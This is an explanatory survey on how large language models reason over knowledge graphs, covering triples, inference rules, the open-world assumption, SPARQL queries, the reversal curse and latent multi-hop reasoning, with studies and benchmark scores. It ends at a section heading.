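# Knowledge graph reasoning with large language models: what it requires and where models fail

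## What is a knowledge graph, and what does reasoning over one require?

A knowledge graph is a set of facts called triples. Each triple links a head entity to a tail entity by a named relation, as in (Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw). An entity is anything with its own identifier, such as a person, a city or a prize, but the tail can also be a plain value like the year 1867. The set is called a graph because it forms a network, with entities as points and triples as labelled arrows between them.

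Knowledge graph reasoning is the derivation of facts that a graph does not contain from those that it does. Logic programs have long done this with explicit rules, and statistical models do it with regularities that they learn from the triples. Researchers now also try it with language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and which answer questions by generating text. Some of a language model's facts are out of date or wrong, whereas an editor can check and correct the facts in a graph. The model, in turn, lets people who cannot write a database query use the graph by asking questions in ordinary language.

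The phrase "knowledge graph" dates back to at least 1972, but its current use stems from 2012, when Google announced the Google Knowledge Graph. Researchers still disagree about the definition. *Knowledge Graphs*, a 2021 survey by Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, defines one as a data graph whose purpose is to gather and pass on what people know about the real world, with entities as its nodes and relations as its edges.

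### Triples, hops and paths

Two public graphs recur in the research on language models. The older is Freebase, which Metaweb launched in 2007 and Google bought in 2010. When it stopped accepting edits on March 31, 2015, it held more than 3 billion facts about almost 50 million entities, according to *From Freebase to Wikidata* (Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2016). Google promised in its *Announcement* (2014) of the closure that the last copy of the data would remain available, and researchers still use it. WebQuestionsSP and Complex WebQuestions, two of the most popular question sets in this field, take their answers from Freebase, so those answers rely on data that is more than a decade old.

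Google chose Wikidata as Freebase's successor. The Wikimedia Foundation, which also runs Wikipedia, has hosted Wikidata since 2012. Volunteers edit it, and by October 2026 it had more than 123 million entries. Unlike Freebase, Wikidata treats statements as claims from different sources, which may contradict each other, so editors can describe a disputed border from both sides.

A hop is one step along a relation from one entity to the next, and a path is a chain of hops. In *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use "topic entity" for the entity that a question mentions and "answer entity" for the one that answers it. A path leads from the topic entity to the answer entity. A question that needs *k* facts is a *k*-hop question. "Where was Marie Curie born?" takes one hop, and "In which country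 is the city where Marie Curie was born?" takes two.

The number of hops needed to reach a fact depends partly on how the graph stores it. In Freebase, one triple links Barack Obama to an intermediate node that stands for his term as president, and further triples link that node to the office, the start date and the end date. Wikidata links Obama directly to the office and attaches the dates to that statement as qualifiers. Getting from Obama to the office therefore takes two hops in Freebase and one in Wikidata, which matters when a benchmark sorts its questions by hop count.

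### Looking a fact up and inferring it

If a knowledge graph has a triple for Marie Curie's birthplace, answering where she was born only requires finding that triple and reading its tail. If no triple states the answer, it has to be inferred. *On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models for Relational Learning* (Trouillon, Gaussier and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a graph in which Alice is the mother of Eve and Eve is the mother of Bob. Alice is therefore Bob's grandmother, but concluding this requires knowing that the mother of one's mother is one's grandmother, which neither triple states. That extra knowledge is a rule, a pattern of the form "if these triples hold, that triple holds". "Grandmother" is an implicit relation here because it holds between two entities although no triple stores it. Many graphs contain only facts, so whoever reasons over them has to write the rules,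 learn them from the data or already have them. A language model has already learned many such rules from its training text, which often describes relations like this one.

Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is always true when the premises are, rather than only usually true. Hogan and colleagues define entailment between graphs using models. A model of a graph is any state of affairs that satisfies all its triples and all the conditions attached to them, and one graph entails another if every model of the first is also a model of the second. For example, if a graph contains the facts that Santiago is a city and that every city is a place, then Santiago is a place in every model of the graph, so the graph entails that Santiago is a place.

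By contrast, 187 of the world's 195 capitals have an international airport. This supports the guess that Santiago has one, with a confidence of 187/195, or 0.959, but does not entail it. The same guess is false for Vaduz, the capital of Liechtenstein. Programs can mine such rules from a graph and assign a confidence to each.

It is easy to confuse the two sorts of rule. Zhou and colleagues discuss which country Justin Bieber was born in, and accept as reasonable the path from Bieber to Stratford, where he lived, and from Stratford to Canada. Canada is the right answer, but the path does not entail it, because people move. The benchmark's answer key relies on his nationality, which does not entail his country of birth either.

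An ontology is a formal statement of the classes and relations in a domain and the constraints on them, for example that every capital is a city and every city is a place. OWL is the most widely used language for writing ontologies. A reasoner is a program that uses fixed logical rules to compute what an ontology entails. One common method, materialisation, applies every rule wherever its conditions match, adds the conclusions to the graph, and repeats until a round yields nothing new. Given that Santiago is a capital, the first round derives that it is a city, and the second derives that it is a place.

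### The patterns that relations follow

R(x, y) stands for the triple (x, R, y) and is read as "x has R y", so parent(Ann, Carl) means that Ann has the parent Carl. The symbol → means "implies" and ∧ means "and". Ontologies can express all the patterns in the table. *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) uses the first four to test programs that predict missing triples.

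| Pattern | Formula | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | R(x, y) → R(y, x) | If Ann has the colleague Ben, Ben has the colleague Ann. |
| Inversion | R(x, y) → S(y, x) | If Ann has the parent Carl, Carl has the child Ann. |
| Hierarchy | R(x, y) → S(x, y) | If Ann has the mother Dora, Ann has the parent Dora. |
| Composition | R(x, y) ∧ S(y, z) → T(x, z) | If Ann has the mother Dora and Dora has the mother Eve, Ann has the grandmother Eve. |
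| Transitivity | R(x, y) ∧ R(y, z) → R(x, z) | If London is in Ontario and Ontario is in Canada, London is in Canada. |
| Single-valued relation | R(x, y) ∧ R(x, z) → y = z | If Ann has the birthplace y and the birthplace z, y and z are the same place. |
| Domain constraint | R(x, y) → x belongs to class C | Whatever has a capital is a territory. |
| Range constraint | R(x, y) → y belongs to class C | Whatever is a capital is a city. |

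None of these rules implies its converse. Every mother is a parent, but a program that has learned parent(x, y) → mother(x, y) labels every father a mother. Liu and colleagues use nearly the same example. Their intended rule requires that someone is a parent and that she gave birth to the child, and the faulty rule drops the second condition. The faulty rule still identifies every mother correctly, so a test of only true cases would never expose it.

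A composition rule can be correct but incomplete. Ann's mother's mother is her grandmother, but so is her father's mother, so a rule that follows only mothers gives no wrong answers but misses a grandmother. Transitivity is the special case of composition in which the two relations being combined and the resulting relation are all the same. It holds for "ancestor", since an ancestor's ancestor is also an ancestor, but not for "parent", since a parent's parent is not a parent.

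Other relations can hold in only one direction. If Ann is older than Ben, then Ben is not older than Ann. Trouillon and colleagues point out that DistMult, a well-known statistical model for predicting triples, cannot represent this. DistMult gives each entity and each relation a list of numbers and scores a triple by multiplying the three lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Because the order of multiplication doesn't change the result, older(a, b) and older(b, a) always get the same score.

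A single-valued relation, such as birthplace, has only one value for each subject. If a graph lists two birthplaces for Ann, the two names must therefore refer to one place, just as "Región V" and "Región de Valparaíso" are two names for one region of Chile. There is a contradiction only if the graph also states that the two places are different. *HousE* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper on another statistical model, sorts relations more finely, by how many partners each side can have: 1-to-1, 1-to-N, N-to-1 and N-to-N. Birthplace is N-to-1, so the question of where Marie Curie was born has one answer, but the reverse question of who was born in Warsaw has very many.

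In an ontology, domain and range constraints let a reasoner infer the types of entities; they don't check the data. If the domain of "capital" is territory and an editor enters a capital for a company by mistake, the reasoner infers that the company is a territory. It finds a contradiction only if the ontology also declares that nothing can be both a company and a territory. Wikidata instead treats its constraints as hints that alert editors to possible errors. Pellissier Tanon and colleagues mention one type error in Freebase, which classed Boston, the city in Massachusetts, as a person.

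### A worked example: Justin Bieber's brother

Zhou and colleagues illustrate inference with the question "Who is the brother of Justin Bieber?". Suppose that the graph has no brother triple for the singer but does contain parent(Justin, Jeremy) and child(Jeremy, Jaxon). Justin has the parent Jeremy and Jeremy has the child Jaxon, which suggests that Jaxon is Justin's brother. Written as a rule, the step is:

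parent(x, y) ∧ child(y, z) → brother(x, z)

The answer is right, but the rule is a poor one, and its faults are a good guide to what correct inference needs.

Reasoning over a knowledge graph first requires tracking the direction of each relation. If the rule's second relation is reversed from child(y, z) to parent(y, z), the path leads from Justin to Jeremy to one of Jeremy's own parents, who is Justin's grandparent. The graph may also store the fact that Jaxon is Jeremy's child only as parent(Jaxon, Jeremy). The original rule then matches nothing until someone applies the inversion parent(x, y) → child(y, x). Conventions also differ between sources. In Freebase the parents relation leads from the child to the parent, while Trouillon and colleagues write mother(Alice, Eve) when Alice is the mother.

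The rule also makes Justin his own brother, because both conditions hold when x = Justin, y = Jeremy and z = Justin. The usual remedy is to add the condition x ≠ z, and Liu and colleagues attach such conditions to their more complicated patterns. This works only if each person has a single identifier. If the graph has a second entry for "Justin Drew Bieber", the two identifiers differ, so the rule still makes the two entries brothers. Ontologies typically allow for such duplicates by not assuming that different names refer to different things. Deciding which entries match can be hard even for people with good data. For the move from Freebase to Wikidata, Pellissier Tanon and colleagues started from two existing lists of matching entries, one from Google and one from Samsung, and the lists conflicted in 6,000 cases.

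The rule also has no condition on sex, so it returns Jeremy's two daughters as brothers. Adding the condition male(z) removes them, but it also removes any son whose sex is missing from the graph.

With these repairs only Jaxon is left. The premises now entail that he is a son of Justin's father and someone other than Justin. They do not entail that the two have the same mother, and in fact they do not: Jaxon is a half-brother. A rule for full brothers has to ask for two shared parents:

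parent(x, p) ∧ parent(x, q) ∧ p ≠ q ∧ parent(z, p) ∧ parent(z, q) ∧ x ≠ z ∧ male(z) → full brother(x, z)

Jaxon does not satisfy this rule, but that alone does not show that he is a half-brother, because a full brother whose mother was missing from the graph would also fail it. To conclude that he is a half-brother, one needs Jaxon's mother in the graph, the constraint that each person has one mother, and the information that Jaxon's mother and Justin's mother, Pattie Mallette, are different people. Whether the original question was about full brothers only depends on English usage, and no rule will settle it.

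Even the two-parent rule depends on what "parent" covers in the graph. Pellissier Tanon and colleagues note that the parents relation in Freebase also includes step-parents. If Freebase lists Justin's stepmother among his parents, then any son she has with Jeremy shares two recorded parents with Justin, and the rule classifies him as a full brother. The rule is applied correctly, but the conclusion is false because the relation includes step-parents.

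The last requirement is a complete set of answers. The path through Jeremy finds only Jeremy's children, so a question about all of Justin's siblings needs the same search through his mother as well. Researchers usually score such questions with F1, which combines precision P, the share of the given answers that are right, with recall R, the share of the right answers that are given. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), scaled here from 0 to 100. Suppose the graph holds all four of Jeremy's children. Asked for Justin's brothers, the bare rule returns all four, of whom only Jaxon is right, so P is 1/4, R is 1 and F1 is 40. Asked for his siblings, with the three half-siblings as the key, it returns the same four people and scores 86. The score is higher because returning his half-sisters is no longer a mistake, although the rule still wrongly returns Justin himself.

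### Why a missing triple means "unknown"

All of this requires the triples to be in the graph, and very often they aren't. Freebase was missing the birthplaces of more than 93% of the people in it, according to a 2013 count that Liu and colleagues cite.

The closed-world assumption treats a fact missing from the graph as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. The closed-world assumption suits a company's staff database, where someone without an entry does not work for the company. Most large public graphs use the open-world assumption, since nobody expects them to list, say, every American.

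*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between the closed-world and open-world assumptions with a small graph about Marie Curie, whose only citizenship triple is Polish. Under either assumption, the graph supports the answer that she was a Polish citizen. If the question is whether she was an Australian citizen, the closed-world answer is "no" and the open-world answer is "unknown". A query for all winners of the Nobel Peace Prize who are not US citizens correctly returns the empty set under the open-world assumption, because the graph may lack the triple for any winner's US citizenship. Negation is hard because, under this assumption, a graph that holds only positive facts can never justify a "no".

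Missing facts also make counts wrong. In the same example, the graph lists two awards for Curie, but she received 37, so its recall for her awards is 2/37, or about 5%. A program that counts the triples will return two, with no indication that awards are missing. Superlatives also depend on counts, so a search for the astronomer who discovered the most planets will give the wrong answer if the record holder is missing from the graph.

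Even treating the count as a lower bound requires assuming that different names always stand for different things. Hogan and colleagues give the example of a graph with a flight to Santiago from Arica and another from Viña del Mar. Under that assumption, there are at least two such flights. Without it, Arica and Viña del Mar might be one city under two names, so we can conclude only that there is at least one flight.

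A list of triples about Justin Bieber's family cannot establish how many siblings he has, or that he has no sister on his mother's side, unless we also know that the list is complete.

An editor can explicitly record a negative fact in a knowledge graph. Wikidata's help page explains that Elizabeth I should have "no value" for the child relation, which is different from leaving it empty, and that Shakespeare's date of birth should have an "unknown value", meaning that he has one but nobody knows it. Editors can also declare a particular list complete. If the list of people Marie Curie advised is declared complete, it follows that she did not advise anyone else.

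Single-valued relations can justify a "no" without any such declaration. If the graph gives Warsaw as Curie's birthplace, a person has only one birthplace, and Warsaw is not Paris, then Curie was not born in Paris. This conclusion requires all three premises.

A looser assumption is that if a graph has one value of a relation for an entity, it has them all. Razniewski and colleagues report that this often holds in practice. It fails for Curie, who was also a citizen of Russia and France.

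### What researchers ask models to do

Knowledge graph question answering (KGQA) is the task of answering questions in ordinary language from a knowledge graph. One way a language model can attempt this is to answer from memory, using only what its parameters retain from training, without access to the graph. If it combines several facts without writing out intermediate steps, this is called latent multi-hop reasoning. If it writes out the steps before answering, those steps are called a chain of thought. For the Bieber question, a chain of thought might name Jeremy as the father, list his children, rule out Justin and the daughters, and end with Jaxon.

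Instead of relying on memory, a language model can answer using relevant material retrieved from an outside source. In KG-RAG, a program retrieves parts of a knowledge graph and gives them to the model. If the graph is small, all its facts can go straight into the prompt. With a large graph, the system has to search hop by hop or by similarity to the question, and the model doesn't see any triple that the search misses.

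Instead of reading the triples, the model can write a query and leave the rest to a database. SPARQL is the standard query language for graphs that consist of triples. With the names simplified, a query for Justin's brothers looks like this:

```
SELECT ?z WHERE {
  :Justin :parent ?y .
  ?y :child ?z .
  ?z :sex :male .
  FILTER (?z != :Justin)
}
```

The words with question marks are variables, and the database returns every value of ?z that satisfies all the lines. As the sibling example requires, the order of the terms fixes the direction, the third line checks the sex and the filter removes Justin. Execution is exact, but the result set is complete only with respect to the graph. A query for laureates without a triple for US citizenship returns every laureate whose citizenship nobody has entered, so its writer has made the closed-world assumption, perhaps without intending to.

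Predicting missing triples is a separate task, called link prediction or knowledge graph completion. The program sees an incomplete graph and has to judge whether a given triple is true, or rank candidates for an empty slot, such as (Justin, brother, ?). Benchmarks for this task need false triples as well as true ones. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers usually make them by replacing one entity in a true triple with a random one and treating the result as false if the graph does not contain it. Some of these "false" triples may be true but missing from the graph.

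The remaining task is to derive what an ontology implies. The model receives class definitions and constraints, often with a few facts, and has to determine whether a statement follows from them or list everything that follows. The statement's truth in the real world is irrelevant. If every city is a fish in the ontology and Santiago is a city, then it follows that Santiago is a fish, and a model that rejects this conclusion because it is false in reality is wrong. An automated reasoner can compute the correct answers, so disputed or missing facts about the real world don't affect them.

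## Do language models respect the logic of relations?

A reasoner that has the rule "spouse is symmetric" adds the reverse of every spouse triple to the graph, however obscure the people are. A language model answering from memory has no such step, and it can get a reversed question wrong for two reasons. It may lack the rule and so not treat marriage as mutual, or it may have the rule but fail to recall the fact when the question starts from the less famous partner. Most of the evidence points to failed recall, though much of it comes from small or old models.

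### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not thereby learn to answer questions whose answer is A. To make sure the model had not seen the facts before, they had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, by training it further on documents that each stated one of these facts. Thirty facts always had the name first and thirty always had the description first, each in thirty paraphrases. Another thirty appeared in both orders, so the model had a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed.

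The test questions had new wordings. When the questions followed the training order, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions and the right description for 50.0% of names. Descriptions are harder to match word for word. In the opposite order, it scored 0.1% and 0.0%, and it gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the same set. Berglund and colleagues saw the same pattern in smaller versions of GPT-3, in Meta's Llama, and with about ten times as many training documents.

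A similar gap appeared in a test on real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 child-parent pairs. Given the parent, it could name the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. This evidence is weaker than the fine-tuning experiment because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training data, GPT-4 itself supplied the pairs, and it may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. That last explanation does not apply to the Llama models, which had no such tuning and showed the same gap.

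The difficulty disappears when the fact is in the prompt. GPT-3 was given "A is B" and three worked examples of the task, and had to reverse the statement. All four sizes of the model scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one.

### Why training in one order does not teach the other

GPT-3 and most other language models are autoregressive, which means that they predict each word from the words before it. Training lowers a loss that adds up how surprising each word was. For the sentence "A is B" the loss is:

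−log P(A) − log P(is | A) − log P(B | A is)

The last term makes B more likely after A, but no term makes A more likely after B. By Bayes' rule, P(A | B) = P(B | A) · P(A) / P(B), so anyone with coherent beliefs who raised P(B | A) without changing P(A) or P(B) would have to raise P(A | B) by the same factor. A network need not do this, because it computes the two probabilities from different inputs, and an adjustment that changes its output for one input can leave its output for the other unchanged. As a rough explanation, Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" stores information about B with the representation of A but need not store anything about A with the representation of B.

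When the prompt includes the sentence, it contains both names, so the model only has to find the right one and copy it.

### A missing rule or a failed recall

The experiments with invented celebrities don't show whether GPT-3 lacked the rule linking a relation to its inverse or couldn't recall a fact in reverse order. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two explanations. Suppose a model has read "A is the father of B" and nothing else about the two. "Who is the son of A?" requires the rule that links father to son, but the answer, B, follows A as it did in training. "Who is the father of B?" requires no rule, because the training text states that fact, but the model has to get from B back to A.

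Zhu and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text generated from synthetic knowledge graphs. Most of the graphs stated each family relation in both directions. Another 500 stated only one direction, and the questions came from these. The best models correctly answered more than 95% of the questions that required the rule linking the two directions but kept the names in the same order. Accuracy was far lower when the order was reversed. It was just as low for symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse word to learn, so a poor grasp of inverse words cannot explain the failure.

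Two other comparisons also support this. The gap almost vanished for people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef"). It was also nearly absent in a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of working from left to right. Zhu and colleagues had trouble training that model and draw only a qualitative conclusion from it.

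Models need many examples to learn the inverse rule. To separate the rule from recall, one test put a fact about two unfamiliar people in the prompt and asked for its inverse. Models trained on 2,000 graphs almost always failed. Those trained on 10,000 completed 95% of the inverse statements correctly when the training text described each graph in ten different ways, but only 13.5% when it described each graph once. OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 small scored 6% before any extra training and 98.89% after training on 50,000 graphs. Recall got worse as the data grew, presumably because a model of fixed size had more names to memorise. At 200,000 graphs, accuracy on questions about memorised people fell below 5%. A model can therefore apply a rule reliably to facts in the prompt while remembering very few of the facts it was trained on.

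The corpus treats father and son as exact inverses, although a father's child may be a daughter, so the models learned a rule that holds only in their synthetic world. With so few names in a prompt, the models may also be able to answer by a shortcut without using a rule. Zhu and colleagues did not test reversed recall in the pretrained GPT-2. They studied only symmetry and inversion in detail and briefly tested a rule that chains two facts, the subject of the next section.

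### Famous and obscure names

If recall depends on the order of words in the training text, it should also depend on which names writers tend to put first. He, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* on Ai2's OLMo 2, whose training text is public. They counted how often the names of Wikidata entities occur in 11 terabytes of that text. Then they asked the model to confirm facts with four symmetric relations (spouse, sibling, twin town and shared border) in both directions, as in "Does Diego Maradona have a sibling named Raul Maradona?" and the reverse. They classed a name as frequent if it occurred more than 100,000 times and as rare if it occurred fewer than 1,000 times.

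Of 1,005 marriages between a frequent and a rare name, the 32-billion-parameter version of the model confirmed 70.9% when the frequent name came first and 45.0% when it came second, so it contradicted itself on at least a quarter of the couples. The gap shrank as the rarer name became more common. For siblings, it was 11.1 points with the rarest names, 4.8 in the middle band and 0.7 when the rarer name occurred 10,000 to 100,000 times. When both spouses had frequent names, the model confirmed 66.6% of marriages in one order and 67.3% in the other, not a significant difference. A Llama and a Qwen model, whose training data is not public, showed the same tendency.

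Since all four relations are symmetric and both names are in the question, the model does not have to know an inverse word or produce a name. It only has to recognise the fact, but its success still depends on the order of the names. He and colleagues conjecture that famous people are more often the subject of a sentence, and that in English the subject usually comes first. They did not measure this directly, because they counted single names rather than pairs of names in a given order. They also asked only about true facts, so a model that is more likely to say "yes" whenever a question opens with a famous name would produce the same numbers. Ruling that out would require questions about false marriages.

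This asymmetry also matters for the celebrity test. He et al. point out that naming the object and naming the subject are equally hard only if the relation is one-to-one. A person has one mother, but a mother may have several children, which is partly why Berglund et al. allowed ten attempts per question.

### Scoring symmetry, asymmetry and inversion

A test that scores each triple separately can't tell whether a model's answers fit together. Mruthyunjaya, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs*, therefore scored related triples jointly. They took pairs of triples from Wikidata, turned each triple into a sentence with the tail missing, and let the model fill the gap. For symmetric and inverse relations the score is:

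pairs with both directions right / pairs with at least one direction right

Suppose that we ask a model about ten mothers and their children, in both directions, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Names the mother and the child | 4 |
| Names only the mother | 3 |
| Names only the child | 1 |
| Names neither | 2 |

The model gets at least one direction right in eight of the ten pairs and both right in four, so its inverse score is 4/8, or 50%. Its ordinary accuracy would be 12 out of 20 answers, or 60%, which does not show that in half of those eight pairs the model got only one direction right.

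This calculation leaves out the two pairs the model got wrong in both directions. The formula gives 0/0 for such a pair, and Mruthyunjaya and colleagues don't specify a value for it. They probably dropped these pairs too, because their published inverse scores look like fractions of totals much smaller than the roughly 1,000 pairs in the test. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) studies synonyms and antonyms and divides by all pairs, which would give 4/10, or 40%, here. The choice makes a large difference for weak models. A model that got one of the ten pairs right in both directions and every other answer wrong would score 100% if the failed pairs are left out and 10% if they are counted.

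For one-way relations, such as date of birth, Mruthyunjaya and colleagues give credit if the model completes the true triple and does not complete its reversal. This test is generous because a model that fails the reversed question out of ignorance gets the same credit as one that rejects it for a good reason, so the reversal curse would raise a model's score. They also classified a relation as asymmetric if at least half of its triples had no reverse in the data. This could misclassify a symmetric relation with many gaps, because under the open-world assumption the reverse of a symmetric fact may be missing.

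These are their scores in percent for three of the models, which are now only of historical interest. BERT is a small Google model from 2018.

| Model | Symmetry | Asymmetry | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.86 | 7.00 | 18.06 |
| GPT-3 | 7.33 | 13.10 | 14.66 |
| GPT-4 | 38.19 | 21.80 | 15.34 |

Mruthyunjaya and colleagues conclude from results like these that larger models are not always better at capturing the structure of a graph. The inversion scores are weak evidence, though. BERT got far fewer triples right than GPT-4, so its score rests on fewer pairs, and neither score shows whether a model failed because it lacked the inversion rule or because it could recall the fact in only one direction.

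### Refusing to reverse a one-way relation

A model that accepted every reversal would be right about marriages and siblings, but it would also accept that every child is its mother's mother. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the phrase "A is B" obscures this problem, because "B is A" is not always a valid reversal. Swapping only the names in "A is the mother of B" produces a false statement, so a test that does this measures whether the model reverses too much.

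The older models wrongly accepted reversals of one-way relations and wrongly denied reversals of symmetric ones. In *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) asked GPT-3 and Macaw, a question-answering model, whether statements about the parts of everyday objects were true, such as whether the yolk of an egg surrounds the shell. Macaw called 58% of all statements true. When it had accepted a one-way statement, it also accepted the reversal 65% of the time. GPT-3 called only 13% of statements true and accepted the reversal of a one-way statement 23% of the time, but it denied 66% of the reversals it should have accepted for symmetric relations. Much of the difference may come from how readily each model answers "true", so a test needs both one-way and symmetric relations.

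Gu and colleagues then added a solver that labels every statement true or false so that no rule is broken and the labels match the model's confidence as closely as possible. If the model's confidence is 0.8 in "the shell surrounds the yolk" and 0.6 in "the yolk surrounds the shell", the solver marks the first true and the second false. Accuracy rose from 54% to 70% for GPT-3 and from 59% to 79% for Macaw. The solver can still keep the wrong statement of a pair if the model is more confident in it.

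Some prompts test converse relations by defining a familiar relation the other way round. *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (2023) reports that accuracy on these prompts tended to fall as models grew, and that GPT-4 did significantly worse than random guessing. It suggests that larger models rely more on the relation's usual meaning and override the definition in the prompt.

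More recent tests also put the facts in the prompt, so models don't need to recall them, and the results vary a lot by model. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory statements about the relative positions of places on a fictional map, and asked them either to infer one more relation or to point out the contradiction. GPT-4o noticed the contradiction in 15% of 380 cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 58%. o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, noticed it in 99%, so this failure is not inherent to language models.

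*Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2026) reports much worse results for five small open models. A typical item gives a sentence about Niels Bohr and his son Aage and asks for the relation from one to the other, offering the right relation, its inverse and an unrelated one. The score is F1 averaged over the relations. On one of the two sets of sentences, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 25 in one direction and 67 in the other, and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion scored 1 and 3, far below what guessing would score.

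The answer key may be part of the problem. In the paper's example, it gives "child" as the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr, since Aage is Niels's child. But some versions of the prompt include Wikidata's definition, in which "child" points from parent to child, which would make the answer "father". The same clash of conventions makes mother(Alice, Eve) ambiguous. This clash can't be the whole explanation, because adding the definitions raised Qwen2.5's scores, to 25 and 70. Replacing the real names with invented ones then cut the 70 to 14, although the sentences stated the relations just as plainly. So this model, at least, was not relying only on the sentence to identify the relation.

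### Training models to go both ways

The most direct remedy for failed recall is to train the model on facts in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, use every training text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed, except within chosen pieces such as names. They report that this performs far better on reversal tasks than standard training with the same amount of computation.

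Another remedy changes what the model has to predict. In masked language modelling, the method behind BERT, the model fills in hidden words from the words on both sides. An autoregressive model can be trained in a similar way if each training text gives the sentence with some words hidden, then the full sentence. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared these methods on the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues. Reversal accuracy was 86.4% for masked language modelling, 45.0% for the autoregressive model with hidden words and near 0% for standard training. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first comes from BERT and the others from Gemma 3, a newer and much larger Google model. When the training never hid A, the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0% with both masking methods. This fits the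 account of the loss above, in which the model learns to produce A from B only if the training makes it do so.

A model also seems to learn the two directions of a relation as separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A simple classifier could not reliably distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between that fact and another one. In the autoregressive model, it could not do so even when the other fact was unrelated. A general operation for reversing facts should have left a recognisable trace, although the classifier could only have detected a linear one.

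All these methods improve recall. Yuan and Vlachos (2025) instead tried to teach the rule in *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives*, which they finished in December 2023. Each of their 400,000 examples pairs a Wikidata statement with its reversal, and the model has to decide whether the first entails or contradicts the second. "Country A borders country B" entails its reversal, while "Nibong station is part of the Singapore rail network" contradicts its reversal. In one version, they replaced the names with Wikidata identifiers so that the model could not rely on what it remembered about the entities. RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT, scored 48.3% with names and 49.7% with identifiers, where guessing gives 50%.

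Their training objective represents the premise p, the hypothesis h and each possible label l as lists of numbers, and measures how far the pair is from a label by

d(p, h) = 1 − cos(h, p ∘ l)

where ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry and cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. Training reduces the distance for the correct label and increases it for the wrong one, up to a fixed margin. They present the measure as sensitive to the order of p and h, unlike an ordinary cosine. As written, though, the sum at its core is the same one that DistMult uses, which does not change when p and h trade places. Only the scaling by the lengths of the lists does.

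With the new objective, the model scored 100% on both versions after 48 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning also reached 100%, but it needed 336 examples, and the model lost more of its earlier knowledge. Its score on a general entailment test fell by 11.2%, compared with 5.8% under the new objective. Whether a reversal follows depends only on the relation, so a model can get a perfect score by learning which of the 14 relations in the data are symmetric. Testing the model on relations that were not in the training data would show whether it had learned anything more general.

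## Can models chain facts without writing out the steps?

Answering "Where was Tom Cruise's mother born?" takes two facts, who his mother is and where she was born. A model that first writes "His mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" only has to recall one fact at a time. In latent multi-hop reasoning, the model has to answer immediately, so it must identify the mother and recall her birthplace without writing her name. Researchers call the entity that links the two facts, here Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the bridge entity.

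Models can chain facts without writing out the steps, but unreliably, and their accuracy drops quickly as the chain grows. Strong open models of October 2026 combined two remembered facts about half the time and hardly ever combined four. They did much better when the facts were in the prompt.

### A single pass through the layers

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers in a fixed order. Each word enters the bottom layer as a list of numbers, each layer adjusts that list using the preceding words, and the top layer predicts the next word. Each layer has its own parameters, so if training has put a fact into just layer 10, the model can use that fact only when it reaches layer 10.

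*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a two-stage account of latent reasoning with the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". In this account, the lower layers retrieve the fact that John Lennon performed "Imagine", and the higher layers retrieve the fact that his spouse is Yoko Ono. If the second fact is stored only in the lower layers, the computation has already passed those layers by the time the model has found Lennon.

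Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, use this to predict accuracy on two-hop questions. If each fact sat in one random layer, two facts would be in the right order half the time, so accuracy should be about 50%, or higher if the model stores some facts more than once. The same argument predicts an accuracy of 1/k! for a chain of k facts, because only one of their k! possible orders works. That is about 17% for three hops and 4% for four. This model is crude, but it provides a baseline for the measurements.

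### Getting the answer without the bridge

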